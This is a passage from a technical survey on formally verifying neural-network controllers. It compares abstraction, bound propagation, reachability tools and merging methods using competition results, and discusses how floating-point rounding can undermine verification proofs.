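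In most of the reported tests, controllers trained on abstract states, or cells, performed about as well as ordinary controllers. Jin and colleagues compared ten pairs, and the controller trained on cells earned a higher reward in four, the same in four and a lower one in two. They attribute the differences to floating-point errors, but this is implausible for the two lower rewards, which were −29 against −26 and −27 against −24. Both were on the task where the ordinary controllers had sometimes failed to reach their goal in simulation, so a higher average reward did not mean a more reliable controller. Jin and colleagues also found that moderate noise in the measured state reduced the reward more slowly for controllers trained on cells, since a slightly wrong measurement often falls in the same cell as the true state.

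Kresse and Lampert ran experiments on harder tasks, in which simulated robots learn to walk or run. For each task, they trained ten controllers of each kind and compared the median rewards.

| Task | Ordinary network | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Four of the five results are close, but on HalfCheetah the lookup tables earned about 35 per cent less reward. Increasing the number of tables per layer from 256 to 1,024 raised the reward only from 7,100 to 7,500. Networks with 2- or 3-bit weights reached 10,500, so low precision alone does not explain the loss. This kind of controller therefore has to be tested on each task.

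An average reward can also hide the kind of loss seen with the cart. If the reward mostly penalises collisions, a cart that stops a metre from the wall may score almost as well as one that stops beside it. An engineer who needs precise stopping would have to measure it separately or verify it as a property.

Later work by Tian and colleagues gives each cell a linear rule instead of a constant action, which can reduce the loss without adding cells. For the cart, the rules 0.25x on [0, 1) and 0.5x − 0.25 on [1, 2] reproduce the original controller exactly with two cells. The verifier must then track how the action depends on the position, because treating them as independent would bring back the false alarm at the wall.

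The evidence on performance and verification comes largely from different tasks. The verified controllers had at most six state variables, while Kresse and Lampert did not verify the controllers for their walking robots, which have many more. Kresse and colleagues call scaling verification and repair to such systems the most important remaining challenge.

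## Keeping the network whole and tightening the bounds

When a trained network cannot be replaced, the verifier can keep every neuron and simplify only what it passes through the control loop, which is either a set of states or a pair of simple functions that bound each neuron's output from below and above. The result is still an over-approximation, but the verifier can adjust its precision for each query and each region of states without having to build, bound or refine a second network.

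Bound propagation does not go through every combination of active and inactive neurons, which weakens the main argument for removing neurons, that each one can double the number of combinations. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) likens the time for one pass to that of the backward pass that computes a gradient during training, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of regions at once on a graphics processor. The largest gains from merging neurons came from adding it to exact solvers such as Marabou, so those results do not show how much merging would help a verifier based on bound propagation.

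### Two lines around each ReLU

Suppose the total z entering a neuron lies between l and u for every state in the region. If l ≥ 0 the neuron outputs z, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs zero, so in both cases the verifier has an exact linear formula. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning that it may be active or inactive, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

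For the cart on [0, 2], the first neuron is always active and outputs x. The second neuron's input is x − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line gives ReLU(x − 1) ≤ 0.5x. Adding the two neurons' contributions gives N(x) ≤ 0.25x + 0.125x = 0.375x, so x⁺ ≥ 0.625x. The verifier has therefore proved in one pass, without splitting anything, that the cart never hits the wall.

Interval arithmetic could not prove this with cells of any size, because it treats the move and the position as independent. The linear bound keeps x as a variable, so the verifier subtracts 0.375x from x before computing the minimum.

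The lower line gives x⁺ ≤ 0.75x − 0.25α(x − 1), which is largest at x = 2, where it equals 1.5 − 0.25α. The next position is therefore at most 1.5 metres with α = 0 and at most 1.25 metres with α = 1, which is exact. Every α gives a valid bound, so the verifier can use gradient descent to search for the α that gives the tightest bound without risking soundness. Repeating the calculation from [0, 1.25] encloses the cart in [0, 0.875], then [0, 0.656], then [0, 0.492]. Four passes therefore also prove that the cart comes within half a metre of the wall, and the real cart needs the same number of steps from x = 2.

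In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then multiplies by the layer's weights and repeats both steps until only the input variables remain. The lines for each unstable neuron depend on its l and u, which the verifier gets by running the same procedure on the part of the network before that neuron.

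### Splitting where the lines are too loose

At x = 1 the cart's second neuron outputs zero, but the upper line allows 0.5. Gaps like this add up when a network has many unstable neurons in successive layers, so the final bound may be too loose. Branch and bound divides the problem and computes new bounds for each part.

One way to tighten the bounds is to split the input region in half. To choose which input to split, α,β-CROWN can multiply the absolute value of each input's coefficient in the current bound by the width of that input's range, and pick the input with the largest product. Smaller regions leave fewer neurons unstable, and the lines that bound the remaining unstable neurons are closer together.

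The other option is to split a neuron at zero and treat its active and inactive cases separately. Bound propagation does not automatically use the constraint that defines each case. When the cart's second neuron is active, x is at least 1 and the next position is 0.5x + 0.25. If the verifier minimises this over the whole region [0, 2], it gets 0.25 at x = 0, which is outside this case. Because x − 1 is non-negative throughout the case, the verifier can subtract β(x − 1) for any β ≥ 0 before minimising and still get a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5 the remaining expression equals 0.75 for every x, which is the exact minimum for the case. The β in the verifier's name refers to this multiplier, which can also be tuned by gradient descent.

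Li and colleagues recommend trying the quickest steps first. The verifier searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries a single bounding pass, and starts branch and bound only if both are inconclusive. Splitting neurons must eventually end for a ReLU network alone, but with a nonlinear plant and no safety margin, the verifier may keep halving regions until it runs out of time.

### How errors grow from one step to the next

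The usual way to follow a loop over many steps is to enclose the possible states in a box after each step and start the next step from that box. The cart has only one state variable, so its boxes are intervals and lose nothing. With more variables, a box loses the relations between them.

Suppose each step rotates two state variables by 45 degrees about the origin. The smallest upright box around a rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square. After eight steps every real state is back where it started, but the verifier's box is 16 times as wide in both directions. This growth, known as the wrapping effect, occurs even if the verifier computes the network's actions exactly.

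Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call this box-by-box method concrete reachability and distinguish it from symbolic reachability. The symbolic method joins copies of the controller and plant, one for each step, and bounds the final state directly as a linear function of the starting state. In the example, the eight rotations together return every state to where it started, so the bound is exact. The method still needs a range for each neuron and each nonlinear plant term at every step, and it takes these from the boxes of a concrete analysis. If the boxes have grown too large, the linear bounds computed from them will also be loose. Akinwande and colleagues therefore use the quicker concrete method by default, and the symbolic one only for the steps where the safety check fails.

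### Curved sets for nonlinear plants

Linear bounds lose information when the plant turns a set of states into a curved one. Suppose the state has two components, s and s², where s ranges from −1 to 1. These states form a curve, and the smallest box around it is [−1, 1] × [0, 1]. If the plant then subtracts the square of the first component from the second, the result is always zero, but the box allows any value from −1 to 1.

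A Taylor model avoids this by storing each component as a polynomial in the starting variables, plus an interval for whatever the polynomial leaves out. Here the polynomials are s and s², the intervals are zero, and the subtraction gives exactly zero. Other functions need a small interval. For example, sin(s) differs from s − s³/6 by less than 0.0003 on [−0.5, 0.5].

Polynomial zonotopes serve the same purpose but describe a set of points. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own parameter between −1 and 1, so it is convex and symmetric about its centre. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the parameters, so it can represent the curve (s, s²) exactly.

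Neither representation completely stops errors from building up. Each multiplication raises the degree of the polynomials, so to keep the calculation manageable, a tool has to replace small or high-degree terms with an interval or with terms in new, independent parameters. This removes the original terms' dependence on the starting state.

ReLU also has a corner at zero, where no Taylor polynomial fits it, so tools need another way to carry the set through the controller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes three. CORA passes polynomial zonotopes through both the network and the plant. JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach bounds the network by linear functions and combines these with the plant's Taylor models.

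### Putting the plant into the same graph

Akinwande and colleagues' verifier, CLIPPER, describes the plant in the form that network verifiers already use, then treats the whole loop as one large network. To do this, it first needs linear bounds for each nonlinear term in the plant's equations.

1. The verifier places a grid over the region and computes a lower and an upper value at each grid point, chosen so that interpolating between them encloses the term. For x² on [0, 2] with grid points 0, 1 and 2, the upper values can be 0, 1 and 4, because a straight line between two points on this curve lies above it. The lower values can each be 0.25 less.
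2. It chooses a slope and shifts a line up or down until it clears all the values. With a slope of 2, this gives 2x − 1.25 ≤ x² ≤ 2x. Any slope is sound, so the verifier can tune it by gradient descent, as it does with α.
3. If these lines are too loose, it cuts the region at a grid point and repeats the second step in each part. On [0, 1], a slope of 1 gives x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x, so the gap shrinks from 1.25 to 0.25.

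The same construction works with planes instead of lines for a term with several variables, such as speed multiplied by the cosine of the heading. An interface called RAIL then inserts each term into the graph as a node with known linear bounds, so bound propagation handles it like an activation function. For each time step, the graph contains a copy of the controller, the plant nodes and a linear node that computes the next state.

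CLIPPER runs branch and bound on this graph. It can split a neuron, or it can split a state variable at any time step. For example, it could treat runs in which the cart is below 0.1 metres after ten steps separately from the rest. Every run belongs to one of the two groups, so proofs for both cover all runs. To choose a split, CLIPPER computes how strongly the bound depends on each candidate. After splitting a state variable, it computes new ranges for all later steps, because the lines for one part are valid only in that part.

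Splitting the set of states mid-run tightens the bounds but takes somewhat longer. Akinwande and colleagues compared this method, with the search limited to 96 parts, with splitting only the initial states. On a benchmark that controls the attitude of a rigid body, the volume of the final set fell by 40 per cent and the running time rose by 15 per cent. For a unicycle model of a car, the volume fell by 27 per cent and the running time rose by 25 per cent.

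### What CLIPPER gained, and where

The main test used 12 problems from *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which gives the results of a yearly competition for closed-loop verifiers. Akinwande and colleagues replaced each plant's continuous motion with a fixed-size jump per time step and adapted the competing tools to match. In this version, eight of the specifications hold and four do not. For those four, the team measured only how long each tool took to compute the reachable sets.

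CLIPPER produced a result on 10 of the 12 problems, CORA on eight, and immrax, a tool based mainly on interval analysis, on seven. CROWN-Reach, OvertPoly, and OVERTVerify each produced a result on four; the last two encode the network and plant as mixed-integer programs. CLIPPER's lead is smaller on the eight specifications that hold, of which it proved six and CORA five.

CLIPPER's largest speedups were over the mixed-integer tools. On the unicycle, whose controller has 500 neurons, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, OvertPoly 3,941 and OVERTVerify 16,348. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle, at 13 seconds, and on two navigation problems, where it took 265 and 7 seconds against CLIPPER's 865 and 106. Akinwande and colleagues suspect the wrapping effect is the reason, because CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes and the reachable set turns with the vehicle in all three problems.

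CLIPPER never split a neuron in these runs. A state split always scored higher, because most of the imprecision came from the plant. Perhaps the best evidence for leaving the network whole is that only seven of the 500 neurons were unstable in the first analysis on the unicycle. If nearly all the neurons already have an exact linear formula, merging them removes little of the difficulty and adds error.

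### The 2026 competition

Four tools took part in the competition's 2026 edition and attempted the same 12 benchmarks with continuous plants as the year before. Sasaki and colleagues stress that the aim is not to rank the tools and that the choice of benchmarks may favour some of them. The table shows the verification times for seven problems. The number in brackets, where reported, is how many subsets the tool divided the initial states into.

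| Problem | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 20 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart with rotating arm | 3 of 100 | 9.0 s | 2.9 s (12) | 66 s (240) |
| Unicycle | 1 of 500 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s (21) |
| Quadrotor | 3 of 64 | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024) | undecided |
| Navigation, standard training | 2 of 64 | 412 s | 135 s (640) | not verified |
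| Navigation, robust training | 2 of 64 | 2.3 s | 22 s (25) | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 | undecided | no result | undecided |

The fourth tool, immrax, reported results on only five of the 12 benchmarks. It assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of at intervals, which reverses the verdict on a pendulum benchmark.

Keeping the network whole does not remove the need to divide the state space. CROWN-Reach cut three of the quadrotor's variables into eight parts each and a fourth into two, and CORA had to split the initial states for the standard navigation controller. CROWN-Reach follows each subset separately through the loop, so it cannot jump from one run to another inside a cell, as a search through a graph of cells can.

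The undecided cases varied in how close they came to a proof. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only with each of its six initial ranges shrunk to a hundredth of the original width. On a double-pendulum benchmark, CORA was undecided, but CROWN-Reach found a proof in 67 seconds with 225 subsets, and JuliaReach found one in 825 seconds with 72.

The docking controller must obey a falling speed limit similar to the one in Docking2D. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The initial states also leave very little margin. At the closest permitted position, the fastest initial speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach succeeded when it halved the range of initial speeds, which widens that margin to about 0.2 m/s. But CORA's reachable set also grew out of control while its simulated runs stayed stable, so the limit is not the only obstacle. The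 problem covers 40 seconds, with one action per second. ReachECO certified its Docking2D controllers over a much longer run, though these were lookup tables and may have started from different states.

Frequent actions also made verification difficult here. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the 10-second benchmark. CORA was the only tool to produce a proof, which covers just 40 per cent of the initial range in each of four variables, or less than 3 per cent of the initial set by volume.

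These tools can often prove that a property is false. CORA and JuliaReach run the loop from a single initial state and rigorously enclose that run, so a violation they find cannot be a product of rounding or over-approximation. CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach all found violations by an airplane controller, and JuliaReach's enclosure confirmed one within seven control periods.

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but one was trained on individual states with ordinary reinforcement learning, while the other was trained by passing whole sets of states through the network and adjusting the weights to suit the entire set. CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the other, and JuliaReach verified only the set-trained one. For this task, training mattered more than the choice of tool. Sasaki and colleagues do not report whether the set-trained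 controller navigates as well as the other.

The running times are not fully comparable. All tools ran on the same server, but the language each is written in affects its speed, and the server's published specification lists no graphics processor, which CROWN-Reach can use to process subsets in parallel. The verdicts also depend on the setting. CORA verified the continuous quadrotor but failed on the version with fixed jumps in the tests by Akinwande and colleagues. CROWN-Reach likewise verified cruise control but failed on it in their tests. Part of CLIPPER's lead may therefore come from the change of setting, even though Akinwande and colleagues checked their configurations against those the tools used in the competition.

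### Larger controllers

None of the competition's controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Unstable neurons may matter much more in bigger networks, so the finding that the plant causes most of the imprecision may not hold for them.

Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on an emergency braking system that reads camera images. A generator network produces an image from the distance to an obstacle, and a convolutional controller turns the image and the car's speed into a braking force. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier joined up to three control steps into one network and bounded it with α,β-CROWN. They divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and their analysis left 3,868 undecided.

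CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these cells and left 2,752 open. Most of the settled cells appear to have needed no analysis of the network, because the car is far enough from the obstacle, or slow enough, for drag alone to stop it in time even if the controller never brakes. The experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining cells to require splitting the controller's neurons. CLIPPER can do this, but has not yet done so on any system they report.

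## Whether the saving outweighs the lost precision

A simpler model saves time only if its easier queries save more than the verifier spends on building the model and dealing with false alarms. For a network, let t be the time a solver needs for the original query, B the time to build the first abstract network, q the average time for a query on an abstract network, and s the average time to check a spurious counterexample and refine. With r refinements, abstraction is faster if

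B + (r + 1)q + rs < t.

Suppose the original query takes 100 seconds (t), building the abstract network takes 5 (B), each query on it takes 10 (q) and each refinement takes 1 (s). With seven refinements, and so eight abstract queries, the total is 92 seconds. With eight refinements it is 103, so abstraction saves time only if seven or fewer are needed. If the original query takes only 2 seconds, building the abstract network alone takes longer. In practice q also rises with the number of refinements (r), because each one makes the network larger.

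The time saved over a batch of queries depends less on how many queries the abstraction settles than on how long those queries would have taken without it. Xiang and Shao trained small substitutes for the ACAS Xu networks and used them to prove two thirds of the queries, but those queries accounted for only a fifth of the time needed to verify every query directly on the original networks.

### Merging on top of faster verifiers

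Early experiments mostly added merging to exact solvers such as Marabou. *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also added it to α,β-CROWN and VeriNet, which both use bound propagation. The paper's tool, ARVerifier, makes the same one-sided merges as NARv but chooses them differently. It counts two neurons as similar if their ranges overlap, their values on a set of sample inputs are close, and their incoming weights are close. It gives priority to merges in later layers, where an error passes through fewer layers before reaching the output.

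Like the earlier tools, ARVerifier uses sample inputs to determine when to stop merging. Those tools drew the inputs at random, while ARVerifier collects them during a gradient search for a violation in the original network, so its inputs are closer to a violation.

The tests used 186 ACAS Xu queries and 150 robustness queries on MNIST networks with two, four or six hidden layers of 256 neurons. Each query had a 30-minute limit. The table shows how many queries each solver solved and its mean time per query. The mean includes unsolved queries.

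| Queries | α,β-CROWN | With merging | Marabou | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186) | 186; 7.9 s | 186; 9.5 s | 180; 147 s | 183; 126 s |
| 2 layers, small input change (25) | 25; 0.4 s | 25; 2.2 s | 25; 35 s | 25; 59 s |
| 2 layers, large change (25) | 25; 0.3 s | 25; 3.3 s | 20; 720 s | 25; 523 s |
| 4 layers, small change (25) | 25; 1.3 s | 25; 5.4 s | 22; 279 s | 23; 241 s |
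| 4 layers, large change (25) | 19; 497 s | 21; 421 s | 7; 1,435 s | 11; 1,310 s |
| 6 layers, small change (25) | 24; 77 s | 25; 52 s | 14; 997 s | 16; 884 s |
| 6 layers, large change (25) | 12; 941 s | 16; 838 s | 4; 1,594 s | 5; 1,454 s |

Merging cut the total time by 11.6 per cent for α,β-CROWN, 12.2 per cent for Marabou and 18.7 per cent for VeriNet, which solved 315 queries with merging and 302 without. But these totals depend heavily on how one counts the unsolved queries. If each unsolved query used its full 30 minutes, which fits the reported averages, α,β-CROWN solved 316 queries in about 3,400 seconds without merging and 323 in about 11,400 seconds with it. The total fell only because seven more queries finished within the limit. Merging therefore helped α,β-CROWN solve a few hard queries but slowed it on most of the easy ones, as the account of computing time predicts.

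It is less clear that smaller networks produced the gain. The first abstract networks for ACAS Xu averaged 267 neurons, against 300 hidden neurons in the originals. For the four- and six-layer MNIST networks, where merging helped α,β-CROWN most, the first abstract networks were only 3 to 4 per cent smaller than the originals. For the two-layer network with small input changes, they were larger, with 560 neurons against 512.

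The α,β-CROWN baseline may also have been weaker than it could be. Liu, Dong and colleagues ran the verifiers with default settings, although they note that α,β-CROWN needs manual tuning to perform best on networks of different sizes. Changing the solver also made more difference than merging did. Marabou settled 16 more queries with merging than without it, while α,β-CROWN, running without merging but with a graphics processor, settled 44 more than Marabou.

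Among the merging tools, all running with VeriNet, ARVerifier settled 315 queries, NARv 306 and the tool by Elboher and colleagues 301. ARVerifier's reported efficiency gains are 26.64 per cent over NARv and 46.87 per cent over Elboher and colleagues' tool, but the two figures are calculated with different formulas. ARVerifier's total time was 21 per cent lower than NARv's, but NARv was slightly faster on ACAS Xu and on the two-layer networks.

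### Using counterexamples without merging neurons

A spurious counterexample shows where an abstraction is too coarse, and a verifier can use this information without merging anything. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses spurious counterexamples in α,β-CROWN to choose which neuron to split next.

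Bound propagation gives a linear lower bound on the safety margin. Over a box of inputs, this bound is smallest at a corner, and the verifier uses the signs of the coefficients to find it. If the bound is not positive at that corner but the real network is safe there, the corner is a spurious counterexample. The verifier then measures how far each unstable neuron's upper line lies above its ReLU at the corner, multiplies this gap by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound, and splits the neuron with the largest product. Neurons score zero if the bound uses their lower line, because the verifier can already adjust that line's slope.

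For example, suppose one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4, and both have the same coefficient. A rule based on width would split the first. But if their inputs at the counterexample are 8 and 0, the gaps are 1 and 2, so splitting the second removes more of the error.

B is zero and s is very small because the coefficients are already available. The number of splits, r, can reach tens of thousands, but each split affects only one branch of the search.

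Li, Song and Li compared their rule with BaBSR and FSB on image classifiers. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound, and FSB tries out promising splits before choosing one. The table shows the mean time and the percentage of queries that timed out.

| Network | BaBSR | Counterexample rule | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 9.8 s; 0% | 7.1 s; 0% | 10.3 s; 0% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 25.2 s; 3% | 30.9 s; 4% | 19.6 s; 2% |
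| CIFAR-10 Base | 40.7 s; 5% | 29.4 s; 4% | 26.1 s; 3% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 8.5 s; 1% | 9.6 s; 1% | 8.4 s; 1% |

The new rule had a lower mean time than BaBSR on two of the four networks and a higher one on the other two, and FSB was fastest on three. These results are more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests in claiming a significant reduction. On the Wide network, the new rule had a lower median time than BaBSR (3.0 seconds against 4.4), so a few hard queries account for its higher mean. On the Deep network, it reduced the mean number of branches from 1,699 to 8 but saved less than 3 seconds.

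The rule depends on using the coefficients of the bound that failed. When Li, Song and Li replaced them with the real network's gradient, the mean number of branches on the Deep network rose from 8 to about 311,000.

The evaluation excludes ACAS Xu because splitting the inputs works well when there are only a few. Most controllers in this literature have few inputs, so the results are more relevant to controllers that read images. The evaluation also does not compare the method with merging.

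Counterexample guidance gave no speed-up in an earlier experiment by Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), reported in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*. Their verifier, NeVer2, can enclose each unstable neuron in a triangle or split it exactly. They took nine ACAS Xu queries on which the property holds but the coarsest analysis could not prove it, and allowed every method to treat six neurons exactly. NeVer2's existing rule, which chooses neurons by the size of their triangles, proved all nine in 6 to 15 seconds each.

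Two new rules also used each neuron's relevance to a suspected counterexample. Each rule was run ten times on each of nine queries. One succeeded in 58 of its 90 runs and the other in 55. Their average times per query add up to 111 and 93 seconds respectively, compared with 94 for the existing rule.

Demarchi and Guidotti attribute the failure to the new rules ranking all the neurons before any are refined. Treating one neuron exactly changes the triangles in later layers, and the existing rule accounts for this by measuring each layer after refining the previous ones. The new procedure also refines only once, while Li, Song and Li compute a new counterexample in every branch. The experiment is therefore evidence against a single round of refinement with a fixed ranking, not against CEGAR in general. It provides little evidence about merging, because NeVer2 kept every neuron.

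### What the leading verifiers do

Li, Song and Li distinguish methods that simplify the network's structure, such as merging, from methods that keep the structure and relax the numerical calculation. They write that state-of-the-art complete verifiers widely use numerical relaxation and refine it by branch and bound. This suggests that merging is not a standard part of the leading tools.

The main public comparison of verification tools is an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) is its latest available report. Eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next edition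 for July 2026 in Lisbon. The competition compares whole tools, so if a tool that keeps every neuron won, the result would not show whether merging neurons could improve that tool.

### How many cells a given accuracy needs

In state abstraction, the processor time needed to compute the graph is roughly the number of cells multiplied by the time per cell. With 100 divisions per variable, two state variables give 10⁴ cells and six give 10¹². The HorizontalCAS analysis took about 11 milliseconds of processor time per cell. At that rate, 10⁴ cells would take under two minutes and 10¹² about 350 years.

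Better-chosen cells can reduce these numbers, but only up to a point. In *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025) derive a minimum number of cells for a given accuracy by treating the abstraction as lossy compression. The cell containing the starting state is the compressed message, and decompressing it gives every run the abstraction allows from that cell.

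They measure the error for one starting state by taking the allowed run that lies farthest from the real one and dividing the squared distance between them by the number of states in the run. The average of this error over random starting states is the distortion D. For a system with n state variables and a fixed run length, the number of cells must be at least

K·D^(−n/2),

where K depends on the system, the run length and the distribution of starting states. To halve the typical distance √D, this minimum rises by a factor of 2ⁿ, which is 4 for two variables and 64 for six. K is larger for systems whose motion is more complex, such as those that drive nearby states apart.

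The theorem assumes a deterministic system whose next state depends only on the present one. A plant with a fixed network controller and no disturbances can meet this condition, since the network is then part of the equations. The theorem also requires a bounded state space, piecewise smooth motion and starting states that are not concentrated on single points. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer leave to future work abstractions in which a controller still has to choose its actions.

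They work out one case exactly. The doubling map x⁺ = 2x mod 1 doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the fractional part. If the starting states are uniformly distributed and each run has l states, the smallest distortion possible with N cells is

D = 7(4^l − 1)/(36·l·N²),

provided N is a multiple of 2^(l−1). For runs of five states and a typical distance of 0.01, D is 0.0001, and the smallest such N is 640. The general theorem guarantees only that about 25 cells are necessary, because the constant they can prove for this system is loose. With an approximation that they suggest for fine partitions, the figure is about 460.

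A second example, with three state variables, used uniform grids with between 10 and 100 divisions per variable. The distortion D was generally about 100 times the lower bound. Since the minimum number of cells varies as D^(−3/2), the bound does not rule out the same accuracy with a thousandth of the cells. However, no one has shown that such a partition exists, and the bound may be too low.

A safety proof may need far fewer cells than an accurate model. For the cart, the single cell [0, 2] is enough, although it gives almost no information about the cart's position. A model that is accurate on average can still fail to prove safety because of one cell at the wall. The theorem therefore limits how closely a finite model can follow the system, but it doesn't set a minimum number of cells for a proof.

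Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer also describe an abstraction that uses the system's stability. If every run approaches a resting point at a guaranteed rate, the verifier can use nested shells around that point as cells, with transitions that only lead inwards. The average error over long runs can then be as small as desired, and the number of shells depends on the rate and the required accuracy instead of growing exponentially with the number of variables. But to build the shells, the verifier needs a function that falls at every step, and with such a certificate many proofs don't need a graph of cells.

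### Is a discrete model realistic?

Manganaris and colleagues say that discrete abstraction allows flexible specifications and provides strong correctness guarantees. But they call the assumption that a discrete model can represent the environment faithfully "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". They add that the number of abstract states can explode and that these methods have attracted less attention than more scalable ones. In their classification, discrete abstraction is the most formal and least scalable approach, reachable-set methods come next, and certificates scale best but prove a narrower range of properties.

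The objection about size is well founded, but the one about realism needs qualifying. Building an over-approximation requires a model of the plant with reliable error bounds, though the over-approximation itself need not be faithful to the environment. Most reachable-set methods need such a model too. In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues themselves say that set propagation relies on highly accurate, deterministic models and has mostly succeeded on small simulated systems. Certificates can be trained from sampled runs without an explicit model, but they also note that a certificate trained this way may violate its conditions on states outside the samples.

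State abstraction's advantage in the specifications it can check may also be shrinking. The survey describes work by Hashemi and colleagues that turns a requirement about behaviour over time into a neural network whose output is negative when a run violates the requirement. An ordinary network verifier can then search the initial states for a violation without building a graph of cells.

Abate, who has developed formal abstractions himself, also advises using them only where they are appropriate.

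### Where each approach fits, and how to compare them

The network experiments suggest trying bound propagation with branch and bound first, and merging only for the queries that remain unsolved. This avoids the overhead of merging on easy queries and may still settle a few hard ones. Merging is most promising when the network is large, the solver splits cases exactly, and the outputs stay well away from the safety limit.

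A graph of cells suits plants with a few state variables, especially if the proof must cover unlimited time or the requirement involves repeated visits to several goals. The verifier can also reuse the graph for other starting states and requirements, which reduces the average computation per question. Following reachable sets is usually better for a small set of starting states over a fixed time, because the verifier can skip regions that the loop never enters. If the only requirement is to remain safe or settle at a resting point, a certificate may make both calculations unnecessary.

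A fair test of merging would run the same solver on the same queries for four versions of the network: the original, one with copied neurons but no merging, one with random merging, and one with guided merging. The safety limit should vary, so that some queries have a wide margin and others almost none. Each result should include the time spent building the network, on failed attempts, and on falling back to the original. The experimenters should also report how many queries each version solves within several time limits, because an average depends too much on the time assigned to queries that time out.

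For state abstraction, a similar test could use a family of plants with two to six variables and the same controller design. Each method would be tested on the same questions for one set of starting states, then ten, then a hundred, to show when reusing a graph saves more computation than building it takes. Both tests could use the annual competition's rules on equal hardware and fixed settings. In the test of merging, the most important version is the second, in which the network is copied but not merged. If the solver did as well on that network as on the merged one, the gain would not come from merging.

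## Whether a proof about the abstraction holds for the deployed system

If an abstraction is sound, a safety proof about it also holds for the original model, x⁺ = f(x, N(x)). In that model, arithmetic and measurements are exact and the plant obeys its equations, none of which is true of a real vehicle or aircraft. The proof therefore shows only that the real system stays safe as long as its behaviour is among those the model allows.

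Without a known bound on the difference between the model and the deployed system, a proof about the model doesn't cover the system, however precise the abstraction is. If the deployed controller's action is always within δ of N(x), the verifier can enlarge the set of allowed actions by δ, as it does for the error of a substitute network. A proof that uses the enlarged set also covers the deployed controller.

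### Rounding

Deployed networks usually compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits. The computer rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, but evaluating 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 the same way gives 1. A neuron adds up many terms, and their order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the computer handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order may also vary between runs.

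Some verifiers account for rounding, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact real-number output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that such bounds need not contain the deployed network's output, even when the network only adds known numbers. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the verifier would still analyse a different function from the one the hardware computes.

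To show how much a network's behaviour can differ between computing environments, researchers altered an image classifier so that its behaviour depended on the numerical precision or the order of additions. The altered networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11 per cent in others. The researchers then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including β-CROWN and DeepPoly, on four such networks. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two networks, although one of these two never misbehaved in any of the eight environments they tried.

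Szász and colleagues conclude that verification should target the deployed network instead of its real-number model. That conclusion is hard to dispute for a network from an untrusted supplier. But they built their networks to exploit rounding, so the experiment does not show that ordinary trained controllers differ much from their models. If engineers can bound the rounding error of an ordinary controller, an allowance of δ may make the proof only slightly harder, provided the system has a safety margin. The cart has no such margin at the wall.

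Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precisions, while some of their own attacks work at the same precision.

They describe what a remedy would need but do not offer a finished one. Bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if the computing environment is deterministic and the verifier follows that environment's exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. Such a proof applies to one environment, and a new processor or library version may invalidate it. Fixed-point arithmetic is another option because its rounding errors are easier to bound. The lookup-table circuits described earlier avoid the problem by computing exactly the function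 that the verifier analyses. Work on floating-point execution continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

### Errors in the verifier

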